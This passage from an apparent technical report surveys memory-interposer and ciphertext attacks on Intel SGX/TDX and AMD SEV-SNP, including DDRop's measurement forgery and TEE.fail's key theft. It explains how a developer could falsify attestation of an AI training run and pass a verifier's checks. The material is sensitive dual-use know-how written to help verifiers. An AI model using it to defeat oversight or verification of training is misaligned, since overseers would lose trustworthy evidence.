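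Battering RAM achieved more on Intel's server SGX, which had resisted BadRAM. Intel acknowledges that the attack gives arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory. Neither of Intel's defences detects an alias created between two enclave addresses after start-up. The ownership bit is still correct because both addresses belong to enclaves, and the search for aliases has already finished.

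SGX's encryption also helps the attacker, because all the enclaves on one of these servers share a memory key. The result of decryption therefore depends on the address, not on which enclave is reading. If an attacker's enclave takes over an address that a victim's enclave used, and the attacker then restores the victim's ciphertext there, the processor decrypts it for the attacker's enclave. AMD prevents this by giving each VM a separate key, which is why the attack on SEV-SNP relies on replaying the measurement.

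On SGX, Battering RAM exposes data directly and lets the attacker change it. It can also lead to false measurements, because Intel lists SGX attestation keys among the assets that the method can be used to attack. An owner with such a key can sign a false quote without tricking the processor into doing it.

This interposer puts the two vendors' older servers at risk. The Hacker News says the attack affects all systems with DDR4 memory, while Intel says it was specific to its third-generation Xeon processors. AMD moved to DDR5 with its fourth-generation EPYC. Recent servers for AI training also use DDR5, so this interposer would not work in them. TEE.fail (WireTap's successor) and DDRop later attacked DDR5 with other interposers.

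### TDX and cryptographic integrity

On Intel machines, Battering RAM's results apply to the server version of SGX. The paper reports no attack on TDX, partly because TDX runs on servers with DDR5, which the interposer built for the attack does not support.

TDX also has better protection available. In May 2025 De Meulemeester and colleagues wrote that TDX provides integrity but not freshness, and that server SGX and SEV-SNP provide neither. Intel recommends using the cryptographic integrity mode to defend against aliasing attacks, and offers it on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. The mode is not available on the third-generation servers that the researchers attacked.

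The mode would block some uses of an alias. The check almost certainly fails if the interposer redirects a read to a different cell, because the processor then receives a line that it wrote for another address. It also fails if software outside the VM has written to the line through an alias.

Replay remains possible in principle. Suppose a VM's address normally maps to cell 1, and the interposer redirects a single write to cell 5. Cell 1 still holds the previous line with its check value. Once the interposer stops redirecting, the VM reads the old line, and the check succeeds. Nobody has shown this with Battering RAM on a TDX server, but DDRop later achieved the same effect on DDR5 by discarding writes.

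The table sets out what the researchers showed for each platform.

| Platform | BadRAM | Battering RAM |
|---|---|---|
| SEV-SNP before AMD's fix | False measurement, exposed data | False measurement, exposed data |
| SEV-SNP with AMD's fix | Blocked at start-up | False measurement, exposed data |
| Original SGX | Exposed write locations only | No attack shown |
| Server SGX | Blocked | Exposed and altered data, including attestation keys |
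| TDX | Blocked at start-up | No attack shown |

### Aliasing by software alone

An attacker does not always need physical access to the memory. If the chip that describes a module has no lock, privileged software may be able to rewrite it. The BIOS could also ignore the chip and configure the memory controller with a false size. Wilke and his co-authors discussed both attacks but carried out neither on a server, because the unlocked modules they had found did not fit their server systems. AMD's description of CVE-2024-21944 allows for both, covering attackers with kernel-level access to a machine with a non-compliant module, as well as those who control BIOS updates.

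*Download More RAM* (Collins, Chothia and colleagues, August 2026) showed that the software route works on ordinary personal computers. It targeted Virtualisation-Based Security, a Windows feature that runs a small secure kernel separately from the main operating system so that even an administrator cannot tamper with it. The attacker needs privileged access to Windows but no physical access. According to Help Net Security's *Windows 11’s strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver*, several consumer memory modules do not prevent software from rewriting critical parts of the configuration chip.

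With an alias in place, the researchers could read and change any memory on the machine, including the secure kernel's. The University of Birmingham's *Attackers can bypass Microsoft's flagship Windows security defences without physical access* adds that this defeats Hypervisor Enforced Code Integrity, which is meant to keep unapproved code out of the Windows kernel. The results cover Windows computers with common consumer memory, and the attack does not forge SEV-SNP or TDX measurements.

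In *DisARMed*, presented the same month, Henes, Bowden and colleagues (2026) used aliasing on Arm processors to compromise the Linux kernel and TrustZone, an Arm feature that separates trusted software from the rest of the system. Their attacker starts from an ordinary program without kernel access, which they describe as a first for aliasing attacks. This work, too, concerns a different kind of system from the confidential VMs that a training job would use.

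The start-up checks on servers should catch an alias of this kind no matter who created it or how, because they test how the memory responds. On a server without such a check, the software route would matter to a verifier who has sealed the developer's machines or inspects them, because a developer with administrator rights and an unlocked module could create an alias without breaking a seal or adding hardware.

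## Reading repeated ciphertext: WireTap and TEE.fail

Largely the same group of researchers published both WireTap and TEE.fail in autumn 2025. Both attacks use an interposer to copy the encrypted traffic between the processor and a memory module, then extract secrets from the copy without decrypting it. Unlike BadRAM and Battering RAM, they don't change what the processor reads from memory.

An observer like this cannot change a training program or restore an old measurement, but can steal a private key and use it to sign a false statement that passes the verifier's checks. The theft is possible because the memory encryption is deterministic and because every signature of the kind used here depends on a number that the signer must keep secret.

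### The secret number behind each signature

Intel and AMD both sign attestation evidence with ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme. The signer has a long-term private key, d, and picks a new random number, k, for every signature. Cryptographers call k the nonce. The hash of the message, h, is public, and so is n, a large prime number that the scheme fixes in advance. The signature itself consists of two numbers, r and s. The signer calculates r from k by a method that nobody knows how to reverse in a practical amount of time, and then calculates s:

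s = k^-1 (h + r d) mod n

Here "mod n" means taking the remainder after dividing by n, and k^-1 is the number whose product with k leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n.

Anyone who receives the message and signature knows r, s, h and n, which leaves one equation with two unknowns, k and d. A second signature adds another equation, but also another unknown k. If an observer learns k for even one signature, however, only d remains. Multiplying both sides by k gives s k = h + r d, and solving for d gives:

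d = r^-1 (s k − h) mod n

For example, let n = 23, r = 5, k = 7 and h = 4, and let the private key d be 9. The signer computes h + r d = 4 + 45 = 49, which is 3 modulo 23. The inverse of 7 modulo 23 is 10, because 7 × 10 = 70 = 3 × 23 + 1. The signer then multiplies 10 by 3 to get 30, which is 7 modulo 23, so s = 7.

An observer who knows k can compute s k − h = 49 − 4 = 45, which is 22 modulo 23. The inverse of 5 is 14, because 5 × 14 = 70 = 3 × 23 + 1. Multiplying 14 by 22 gives 308 = 13 × 23 + 9, so d = 9.

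Real keys use an n of 256 bits or more, which is far too large for anyone to try every k. But anyone who learns a single k can compute the long-term key with the same short calculation.

### How a table lookup reveals the number

To produce r, the signer multiplies a public point P on an elliptic curve by k, which means adding together k copies of P. A 256-bit k is too large to add the copies one at a time, so software usually prepares a table of small multiples of P and works through k a few bits at a time.

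In the example, k = 7 is 0111 in binary, which splits into 01 and 11, or 1 and 3. The software fills a table with 0P, P, 2P and 3P. It looks up entry 1, which is P, and multiplies it by 4 to make room for the next two bits. It then looks up entry 3 and adds it, which gives 4P + 3P = 7P.

Suppose, for simplicity, that every entry passes through the same place in memory, both when the software fills the table and when it retrieves an entry. While the table fills, an observer on the memory bus records these ciphertexts:

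| Entry | Bits of k that select it | Data | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 0P | c0 |
| 1 | 01 | P | c1 |
| 2 | 10 | 2P | c2 |
| 3 | 11 | 3P | c3 |

The table contains no secrets. P is public, and the software fills the entries in a fixed order, so the observer can label each ciphertext. During signing, they see c1 and then c3, which correspond to 01 and 11. These bits make k = 7, and the formula gives d = 9.

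In their poster on TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues describe building a dictionary from the table's ciphertexts, matching each retrieved entry against it and reading off the corresponding bits of k. If the software processes a 256-bit k four bits at a time, it makes 64 lookups in a table of 16 entries, so the dictionary for each block of memory needs at most 16 ciphertexts.

The position of a secret in memory can also shorten the dictionary. AMD's guidance for software developers (2022) gives the example of an 8-byte secret that straddles two encryption blocks, with only its first byte in the first block. If the other 15 bytes of that block stay the same, the block has 256 possible ciphertexts, one for each value of the secret byte.

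*Cipherfix* (Wichelmann, Pätschke and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the dictionary attack from a collision attack, in which the observer only checks whether a write changed the ciphertext. If the program's secret determines whether the data changes, this check reveals the secret without a dictionary.

### Why constant-time code does not prevent this

Programmers who write cryptographic software have long known that attackers can learn secrets from a program's running time and from the addresses it uses. An ordinary lookup of entry 3, for example, reads from that entry's address. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that enclaves can leak secrets through addresses too, because the processor encrypts the data it sends to memory but not the addresses. By recording addresses on a machine with the original SGX, they worked out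 confidential data from a spell checker and a program that stores data in memory for quick retrieval.

The standard defence is constant-time code, which runs the same instructions and uses the same addresses whatever the secret is. A constant-time lookup reads every entry in the table and uses arithmetic to discard all but one, so an observer sees the same sequence of addresses for every k.

The software still has to write the selected entry to memory, and the ciphertext there depends on which entry it was. Constant-time programming hides where a program reads and writes, but not whether the data is the same as before. Client SGX hid this too, using per-line counters that server memory encryption lacks.

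Wichelmann and colleagues illustrate the problem with a routine that swaps two values, p and q, if a secret bit b is 1. The routine turns b into a mask of all zeros or all ones, computes t = mask AND (p xor q), and replaces p with p xor t and q with q xor t. If p = 5 (0101 in binary) and q = 3 (0011), then p xor q is 0110.

| Secret bit b | Mask | t | New value of p | Ciphertext of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
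| 0 | 0000 | 0000 | 0101 | Same as before |
| 1 | 1111 | 0110 | 0011 | Different |

In both cases, the program writes to p and q and takes the same time. An observer still learns b by comparing the ciphertext of p before and after the write.

AMD's guidance applies this to the Montgomery ladder, another method of computing kP. The ladder processes k one bit at a time, and each bit determines whether it swaps two intermediate values. An observer who can tell whether it swapped them in each round may be able to recover k.

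As a defence, AMD suggests that the ladder write each result to a new location, so that the ciphertext changes whether or not a swap took place. *Cipherfix* instead rewrites existing programs to combine secret data with a new random mask before every write. The mask must be long enough, because with an 8-bit mask Wichelmann and colleagues expect a repeat after as few as 16 writes. One version of their tool therefore masks neighbouring bytes at the same time.

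A lot of code needs these repairs. In *CipherH*, Deng, Li and colleagues used an automated tool to search three common cryptographic libraries (OpenSSL, MbedTLS and WolfSSL) and found more than 200 vulnerable places. The libraries' developers confirmed or patched representative cases. A verifier could approve only training software that uses repaired libraries, which would protect the keys that software holds but not the keys inside Intel's own attestation enclaves, because neither the verifier nor the developer writes the enclaves' code.

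### Ciphertext Hiding

The first people to exploit this leak did not need an interposer, because on early SEV-SNP systems the hypervisor could read a confidential VM's encrypted memory, although it could not decrypt it. In *CIPHERLEAKS*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used this access to steal private keys from OpenSSL's constant-time code for ECDSA and for RSA, another signature scheme. They watched the page where the processor saves a VM's registers (the small storage cells inside a core) whenever it stops running that VM.

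AMD gave this vulnerability a CVE number and changed the firmware of its third-generation EPYC processors to disguise the register values differently each time it saved them. This protected only one page of the VM's memory. In *A Systematic Look at Ciphertext Side Channels on AMD SEV-SNP*, Li, Wilke and colleagues showed that an attacker could use any page, including those that hold the kernel's data. AMD then published guidance for software developers, warning that the leak could be exploited by a hypervisor or by someone with physical access who monitored the bus between the processor and memory.

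Ciphertext Hiding is meant to stop the hypervisor from reading ciphertext. AMD introduced it on its Zen 5 processors, according to AMD's *SNPeek* bulletin. When software without permission tries to read a confidential VM's private memory, the processor returns a block of ones instead of the ciphertext, as Christopherson (2025) explains in *[GIT PULL] KVM*, a request to add support for the feature to Linux 6.18. Whoever runs the host has to switch the feature on.

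The ciphertext still crosses the bus, however. *CipherGuard* (2025), published months before WireTap, pointed out that an attacker could get it by snooping on the bus as well as through software.

### WireTap on DDR4 servers

WireTap, by Seto, Duran and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, carried out the attack on Intel's server version of SGX, using a third-generation Xeon server with DDR4 memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the researchers slowed the memory traffic enough to record it, forced the enclave's data out of the processor's cache and onto the bus, and extracted the machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. The machine had fully trusted status at the time.

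With this key, they could sign quotes for an enclave they had built. They used these quotes to obtain the keys that protect contract data on Phala and Secret, two blockchain networks that run confidential programs in SGX enclaves.

The equipment cost less than $1,000 second-hand. Chuang and colleagues compare this with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 and conclude that people had greatly overestimated the cost of such attacks. The earlier figure was the purchase price Lee and colleagues gave for one commercial analyser. They also listed two others that could be rented for $6,500 and $8,000 a month, so an attacker with a modest budget already had a cheaper option in 2019.

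Commercial analysers can keep up with memory at its normal speed. Lee and colleagues calculated that recording all the data on one common type of DDR4 memory would produce almost 18 gigabytes a second. Keysight (2025), which makes test instruments, notes that the WireTap researchers used an analyser running at a reduced speed. Their analyser was cheap, but they had to slow the memory down to use it.

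The lower price matters especially to blockchain networks that anyone can join with a home server by presenting a valid quote. Some of these networks had argued that physical attacks needed controlled laboratories and expensive equipment. These networks are also the closest existing parallel to a self-attested training run, since whoever presents the evidence owns the machine and may profit from falsifying it.

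### TEE.fail on DDR5 servers

WireTap did not establish whether newer servers with faster DDR5 memory were safe. In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues published TEE.fail, which they believe is the first attack of this kind on DDR5 systems. They again spent less than $1,000.

Chuang and colleagues tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon Scalable and Zen 5 AMD EPYC processors, but they say their results affect nearly all server TEEs then on sale. In its announcement, Intel named its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 family as the DDR5 platforms concerned.

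#### Intel's provisioning certification key

On Intel servers, TEE.fail targeted the provisioning certification key, which is more important than the key WireTap had taken. An Intel-signed program on each machine, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, holds this key and uses it to certify the attestation keys that sign the machine's quotes. Intel's own certificates authenticate the provisioning certification key, and both SGX and TDX depend on it.

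Chuang and colleagues recovered the key by watching a single signing operation. They could then use it to certify an attestation key they had made themselves, and use that attestation key to sign quotes for software running outside any TEE.

The machine had the status UpToDate, Intel's rating for a platform with all current security updates, so a verifier that requires recent firmware would have accepted it. The rating was accurate, because no available update would have stopped the attack. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update (a patch to the processor's internal instructions) can change the memory encryption engine of existing processors.

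Intel's cryptographic integrity mode does not prevent this attack either, because its check value detects changes to data, and an observer who only reads the bus does not change any.

#### An OpenSSL key from an AMD virtual machine

On the AMD server, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL's constant-time ECDSA code inside a confidential VM with Ciphertext Hiding. *CIPHERLEAKS* had achieved much the same result from the hypervisor in 2021. Ciphertext Hiding blocked that software attack, but TEE.fail read the ciphertext from the memory bus instead. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that nobody had previously extracted keys from SEV-SNP with this protection.

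The stolen keys belonged to software inside the VM. Chuang and colleagues do not claim to have taken AMD's attestation key, which the separate secure processor uses to sign reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* likewise credits TEE.fail with obtaining Intel's provisioning key but, on AMD, with making ciphertext attacks possible again. An owner can therefore forge the quote itself on Intel, while the report on AMD is still genuine.

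An owner who copies a key from inside the VM can still mislead a verifier if the attestation report authenticates that key and the training program uses it to sign a list of its datasets. The owner can sign a shorter list with the copied key, and the verifier will accept it as the program's own. TEE.fail demonstrated this kind of key theft against OpenSSL, but nobody has demonstrated it on a training run.

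#### Secret Network's master key

In a third experiment, Chuang and colleagues tested whether the rest of the system would be safe if Intel rewrote its own attestation enclaves so they no longer leaked. They used Secret Network, which had a market value of about $57 million. All of the network's validators, the computers that process its transactions, share one master key, and each stores it in an SGX enclave.

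WireTap had already broken Secret's confidentiality by using forged quotes. This time the researchers watched the Secret enclave itself and extracted a private key that the validator uses for key agreement, a procedure in which two computers establish a shared secret. That key gave them the network's master key. They deliberately left attestation alone, so they did not attack the enclave that signs quotes or need the provisioning certification key.

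Elliptic-curve key agreement multiplies a point by a number, as signing does, but the number is the private key itself. Any bits of it that leak are bits of the key, so the attacker does not need the ECDSA formula.

Protecting Intel's attestation enclaves would therefore not be enough. Any program that handles a valuable key in deterministically encrypted memory needs its own protection.

### What an attacker needs

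The attacker needs control of the host's software as well as physical access. SGX and TDX work only on Intel servers with at least eight memory modules, and the TEE.fail interposer can observe only one memory channel, the path between the processor and one part of its memory. Chuang and colleagues therefore modified the host's operating system so that the data they wanted passed through that channel. They also controlled when the protected program ran, to match the recorded traffic to the right step of the calculation. A thief or technician with an interposer but no administrator access could not have used this method, but a developer who runs its own servers has both physical and administrator access.

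WireTap also needed a slowed memory bus. If a cloud operator used the attack against a customer, the customer might notice the poor performance. A developer needs the slow memory only while taking the key, and can then remove the interposer, restore the normal speed and train as usual. According to SecurityWeek, the WireTap researchers listed higher bus speeds among the possible defences. TEE.fail succeeded on DDR5, but the poster does not give the memory speed used, so the result does not show how well that defence would work.

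The WireTap and TEE.fail interposers don't change any data, so a passive attack can falsify a claim about training only through a stolen key. *TEE Anchor* (2026) nonetheless traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM to deterministic encryption, which lets an observer recognise repeated ciphertext and lets an attacker put old ciphertext back.

Intel and AMD have not reported anyone using either attack outside research, but the lack of reports is little evidence of what a developer could do unnoticed on its own premises. The processor receives the same data it would have received without the interposer, so it has no error to record. A verifier who sees only a signature cannot tell whether it was made with a copied key or inside the enclave, because both are equally valid.

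## Discarded memory writes: DDRop

WireTap and TEE.fail copy memory traffic without changing it, and Battering RAM changes it only on DDR4 servers. In September 2026, researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google published DDRop, an interposer that discards some of the processor's writes to DDR5 memory. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers say it is the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, where earlier attacks only read data. They are due to present the paper in November at ACM CCS, a computer security conference.

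The most important result for a verifier is that someone who runs a confidential VM on their own TDX server can give that VM a false measurement, and the genuine processor will attest to it.

### A page that nobody cleared

Suppose a confidential VM stores the number 40 in page 12 of memory. Trusted firmware later takes over the page and clears it by writing 0. The encryption key does not change, and c40 and c0 are the ciphertexts of 40 and 0 at that address.

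| Step | Sent to memory | Memory normally holds | Memory holds if the second write disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The VM stores 40 | c40 | c40 | c40 |
| The firmware clears the page | c0 | c0 | c40 |
| The firmware reads the page | Nothing | c0, which decrypts to 0 | c40, which decrypts to 40 |

In the last column, the processor decrypts c40 with the right key and tweak, and gets a number that it had earlier encrypted at that address. Server memory encryption lacks freshness, so the processor has no record of the later write. It usually sends a line to memory to free space in its cache, so it no longer has a copy to compare. In cryptographic integrity mode, the old check value is still stored with the old line and still matches it.

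Discarding a write is easier than replaying old data, which requires an interposer on the bus to record ciphertext and put it back later at the speed of the memory. With DDRop, the old data stays in the memory module, so the interposer does not have to read or store it. However, the attacker has to plan ahead, because a write that goes through destroys the earlier value. The data the attacker wants to keep must already be in memory when the write that would overwrite it arrives.

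### Why DDR5 needed a different method

On DDR4, most address bits have their own signal line, so Battering RAM's interposer can hold one bit at zero and leave the rest of the command intact. DDR5 sends commands and addresses in several steps over fewer, shared lines. A line that carries an address bit at one moment may carry part of the command at the next, so holding it steady would also garble the command. De Meulemeester and colleagues call the older aliasing methods impractical on DDR5 but do not claim that aliasing is impossible there.

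DDRop exploits DDR5's error handling. A memory module checks whether each command has arrived intact. If not, it ignores the command and alerts the processor. DDRop causes such an error and suppresses the alert, so the module discards a write and the processor continues as if the write had succeeded. The check works well against electrical noise, but it uses no secret key, so it doesn't protect against someone who causes errors on purpose.

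The parts for one DDRop system cost $159 in a production run of ten, not counting assembly or research. The researchers have published the board designs, firmware and attack code, so others can skip much of the research. Installing the interposer takes minutes, and the attacker does the rest in software, using control of the hypervisor and the BIOS.

DDRop is also harder to notice than earlier DDR5 interposers, which were bulky and had to slow the memory bus. It runs at the memory's normal speed, so a cloud customer would see no slowdown. A start-up search for aliases would find nothing, because every address still maps to its own memory cells.

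A developer attesting its own run doesn't have to hide the device from a customer, because no customer is using the machine. The verifier needs to know what the developer could falsify by discarding a few memory writes.

### From a stale page table to control data

A virtual machine uses its own addresses, which page tables translate into physical ones. On TDX, trusted firmware called the TDX module manages confidential VMs on the hypervisor's behalf. *Closing the Intel TDX Page Fault Side Channel*, a post on the forum of the blockchain organisation Flashbots, explains that the module manages these VMs' page tables as Secure Extended Page Tables. The hypervisor can request changes to the tables but cannot write to them itself. The processor encrypts the tables in memory with the key of the VM they belong to.

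When a VM needs another page table, the hypervisor supplies a page of memory and the TDX module fills it with empty entries. DDRop discards these writes, so the page keeps its old contents. De Meulemeester and colleagues had prepared those contents to decrypt to working page-table entries.

This is possible because a VM's data and its secure page tables share an encryption key. In the example, page 12 once held the number 40 as ordinary data. If the TDX module turns page 12 into a page table and DDRop discards the clearing write, an entry that should be empty still contains 40. One of the VM's addresses now leads to physical page 40, even if that page belongs to someone else. A real entry also contains permission and status bits, which the attacker has to prepare in the same way.

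The attacker must control the hypervisor and one confidential VM on the machine, but does not need a bug in anyone else's software. The hypervisor decides when to supply the new page, so the attacker can predict when the clearing writes will happen. The researchers report that this step works every time and lets the VM map its memory onto any physical address in the server.

Those addresses include the TDX module's control structures. Each confidential VM has one, which records its launch measurement and whether debugging is on, among other things.

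A stale page table has a very predictable effect, although in 2020 AMD considered the effects of tampering with encrypted memory hard to predict. Once the stale table is in place, the attacker can use ordinary reads and writes, and the processor handles the encryption.

The processor always applies the key of the VM making the access, so the effect of those reads and writes depends on whose memory they reach. De Meulemeester and colleagues demonstrated one attack on another party's VM and a different one on the attacker's own VM.

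| | Switching another party's VM to debug mode | Falsifying the measurement of the attacker's own VM |
|---|---|---|
| Key that encrypts the control structure | The other VM's | The attacking VM's |
| What the attacker can write there | Random-looking data | Any chosen value |
| Logical integrity | Attack works | Attack works |
| Cryptographic integrity | Attack fails | Attack works |
| What the attacker gains | The other VM's memory in plaintext | A valid report with a false measurement |

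### Switching another VM to debug mode

TDX has a debugging interface through which the hypervisor can read and write a VM's memory. In normal use the VM's debug flag is off and the interface does not work, which is why verifiers check that flag. De Meulemeester and colleagues turned the flag on in a VM that had started with it off.

The attacking VM does not have the victim's key. Let E_A stand for encryption with the attacking VM's key and D_V for decryption with the victim's. If the attacker writes x over the part of the control structure that contains the flag, the processor stores E_A(x). When the TDX module next reads that location, it gets D_V(E_A(x)), which looks random. The flag is a single bit, so each attempt has a 50% chance of turning it on. If the attempts are independent, the chance that ten all fail is about one in a thousand.

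Once the flag is on, the hypervisor copies the victim's memory in plaintext. The attacker then restores the original control structure, and the VM continues with the same attestation status and no sign of the change. The attacker does not need the victim's key to restore it. The attacking VM reads the original ciphertext C as D_A(C), which is meaningless, but writing that value back to the same address stores E_A(D_A(C)), which equals C.

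Logical integrity, TDX's default mode, allows this because its ownership bit records only that a confidential VM wrote the line, not which one. In cryptographic integrity mode, the check value also depends on the key, so the TDX module detects the change when it reads the control structure with the victim's key. The Hacker News reports that the researchers demonstrated debug switching and reading a victim's memory only under logical integrity.

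Cryptographic integrity mode therefore gives cloud customers a real defence against this attack. A developer attesting its own run would use the attack mainly to obtain any private key that the approved software generates inside the VM. The developer could run the approved image honestly, use a second VM on the same server to switch the first to debug mode, copy the key and sign a false list of datasets. The debugging interface also permits writing, so a developer might be able to change the approved program after launch, although the researchers describe using it only to read. A verifier who can confirm that the server runs in cryptographic integrity mode can rule out both the key theft and the program change.

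### Falsifying the measurement of one's own VM

In the other demonstration, the attacker starts a confidential VM containing any software they like, including a backdoor. The TDX module measures the VM correctly and stores the result in the VM's control structure. The attacker then uses a stale page table to give the VM access to that structure.

The processor encrypts the structure with this VM's own key, so the VM can read it in plaintext and write exact values to it. The VM replaces its launch measurement with that of a legitimate workload. When it requests an attestation report, the TDX module copies the false measurement into the report. The report is valid, so the altered VM passes remote attestation as the trusted VM.

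Cryptographic integrity does not prevent this attack, because the check value shows only that the line was written at this address with this VM's key, which is also true of the attacker's write. The processor computes a new, correct check value for the false measurement, as it would for any other write by the VM. The stale page table also passes the check, because the old line still has the check value the processor computed for it.

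The attacker has to know the approved measurement, but anyone who has the approved software can calculate it. Unlike in BadRAM's replay on SEV-SNP, the approved image never has to run on the machine.

DDRop also differs from TEE.fail, which stole a key that could sign quotes for software running outside any TEE. DDRop does not extract the signing key. The altered software runs in a confidential VM on a genuine Intel processor, and only the attested description of that software is false.

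### The same access in a self-attested run

A cloud operator can falsify the measurement of its own VM to impersonate a customer's. The operator starts an altered VM in place of the one the customer sent, and the customer checks the report and entrusts its data to the altered VM. The operator gains only if that data is worth stealing.

A developer that attests its own training run already has the control that DDRop requires, and does not need to impersonate anyone or break into another party's VM. Cryptographic integrity separates VMs with different keys, but here the developer carries out the attack from the same VM whose measurement it wants to change.

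Suppose the developer runs an altered training program that omits one dataset from its record, then uses DDRop to replace the measurement with the approved one. The verifier's usual checks would give the following results.

| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The certificates lead to Intel | Pass | The processor is genuine |
| The firmware is up to date | Pass | The attack works on an up-to-date system |
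| The report contains the verifier's random number | Pass | The altered VM requests a new report |
| Debugging is off | Pass | The developer does not need to turn it on |
| The measurement matches the approved software | Pass | The developer has written the approved value |
| The dataset record matches the hash in the report | Pass | The altered program supplies both |

Even a careful review of the approved program's source code would not reveal the problem, because the developer runs a different program. The other values in the control structure are no more trustworthy than the launch measurement, because the VM can write to the whole structure.

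De Meulemeester and colleagues showed this with their own rogue VM, and nobody has reported doing it with a large training job. But the attack targets the TDX module's records, not anything the VM computes, so the size of the job should make little difference. The developer could change the measurement before training starts or just before requesting the report.

The interposer must be in the server when the write is discarded, and it would have to stay there until the VM shuts down because nobody can safely remove a memory module from a running server. An inspector who opened the server during the run might find the interposer, but might see only an ordinary machine afterwards.

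In principle, a developer could also run the approved training program and discard a write to its dataset record, so that the program signs an incomplete record. This would be harder than the attack on page tables. The hypervisor decides when the TDX module sets up a page table, but a program's data can stay in the cache for a long time and reach memory at times that are hard to predict. The published case studies do not include an attack of this kind.

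### Weaker results on AMD

SEV-SNP also lacks freshness, and De Meulemeester and colleagues say that DDRop can interfere with protected VMs on AMD servers. They also list the server version of SGX as affected. But they claim forged attestation evidence only for TDX, and SC Media describes the impact on SEV-SNP as more limited.

The design of SEV-SNP may explain part of the difference. The TDX attack relies on a VM preparing data that later decrypts as its own page table, which is possible because both are encrypted with the same key. On AMD servers, the hypervisor keeps the corresponding page tables. The secure processor encrypts the launch measurement with a separate key, so data that a VM left in memory would not decrypt to a chosen measurement.

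BadRAM and Battering RAM both produced false SEV-SNP measurements, and two attacks published in 2026 forge reports without physical access, so a verifier should not conclude that AMD's reports are safer. One of the 2026 attacks, Fabricked, also discards writes, but inside the processor. Tom's Hardware explains that AMD's secure processor normally fills in the Reverse Map Table at start-up. An attacker who controls the BIOS can change how the chip routes memory traffic so that these writes go nowhere, while SEV-SNP still reports a successful start. The hypervisor then controls the table. The researchers used this control to forge attestation reports and to switch a VM to debug mode after attestation, and they succeeded every time on Zen 5 processors.

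*Mior* (2026), another paper for ACM CCS, describes an attack that diverts the secure processor's reads as well as its writes to a device the attacker controls. The secure processor's start-up checks therefore pass even though it has not initialised critical memory protections. As with Fabricked, a hostile hypervisor can then read and change a confidential VM's memory or forge valid reports.

AMD fixed Fabricked in firmware. An SEV-SNP report lists the platform's firmware versions, so a verifier can refuse reports from machines without the fix. The DDRop researchers told Intel and AMD about their attack before publishing it, but both companies placed it outside their threat models, as they had with earlier physical attacks. According to SC Media, a simple software patch is not feasible because the weakness is in the hardware, so a verifier has no patched version to require.

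A verifier also cannot rely on the cryptographic integrity mode that Intel recommended after Battering RAM, because owners can still falsify the measurements of their own VMs when it is enabled.

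## Forged attestation evidence and its revocation

False evidence can reach a verifier in two ways. In DDRop, a genuine processor signs a false measurement, while in TEE.fail, someone signs a false statement with a copied key. Both pass the verifier's checks, but the attacks differ in what the owner must do to the machine and in what the verifier can refuse once it learns of the problem.

### Intel's and AMD's signing chains

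On an Intel server, two Intel-signed enclaves link the quote to Intel's certificates. Intel's root certificate certifies an intermediate one, which certifies the server's provisioning certification key. The Provisioning Certification Enclave uses that key to certify the Quoting Enclave's attestation key. When a confidential VM requests a quote, the TDX module supplies a description of the VM. The Quoting Enclave checks that the description comes from the same machine, then signs it with the attestation key.

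AMD's chain is shorter because the secure processor signs the report itself, using its Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's root key certifies one intermediate key for each processor family. The intermediate key then certifies the VCEKs, which differ for every chip and firmware version.

The table shows where attacks enter the two chains. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes one of these attacks, the theft of a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

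| Part of the chain | Intel | AMD | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's certificates | Root and intermediate | Root and one intermediate per processor family | No attack shown |
| Processor-specific key | Provisioning certification key | VCEK | TEE.fail (Intel), root-secret theft (AMD) |
| Key that signs the evidence | Attestation key | VCEK | WireTap (Intel), root-secret theft (AMD) |
| Measurement in the evidence | From the TDX module | From the secure processor | DDRop (Intel), BadRAM, Battering RAM, Fabricked and Mior (AMD) |

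### False measurements and stolen keys

To falsify a measurement, the owner has to tamper with the server that signs it. DDRop needs an interposer in that server when the write is dropped, and BadRAM needs an altered memory module. The altered software also has to run in a confidential VM on the same server. A verifier who knew that nobody could tamper with the server could rule out both attacks.

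The owner needs the server only long enough to copy its signing key. Chuang and colleagues state that they can then sign forged attestation data on any processor. Because no Quoting Enclave is involved to check where the data came from, the forger can put anything in the quote, including the approved measurement, a debug flag set to off and the verifier's latest random number.

The forged quote can also get a good security rating. A verifier rates an Intel platform by comparing version numbers in the processor's certificate and in the quote with a list that Intel publishes. The certificate genuinely belongs to the server the key came from, and the forger fills in the numbers in the quote. Chuang and colleagues took their key from a server rated UpToDate, so a TDX quote forged with it can receive the same rating, although no TDX machine produced it.

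However, a copied provisioning certification key identifies only one server. If a developer says a training run used 500 servers, the verifier can ask for 500 quotes, each with a different processor certificate, and a forger would have to copy a key from every server. That would take a lot of work, although copying each key requires watching only one signing operation. If the verifier asks for a single quote covering the whole run, the forger needs only one copied key.

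### The BuilderNet demonstration

Chuang and colleagues tested what forged quotes could do to BuilderNet, a block-building system for the Ethereum blockchain. Ethereum records transactions in blocks, and companies called block builders choose which pending transactions go into each block and in what order. A builder who sees a large purchase coming can frontrun it by buying first and selling at the higher price that follows. BuilderNet runs its building software in TDX so that users don't have to trust the operators, and it handles millions of dollars in value each month.

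The researchers showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and frontrun its users without detection. They also broke TDX's guarantees for every application built on dstack, a toolkit from Phala for running ordinary software packages in TDX. These applications relied on TDX quotes, which the researchers could forge without exploiting any flaw in the applications themselves.

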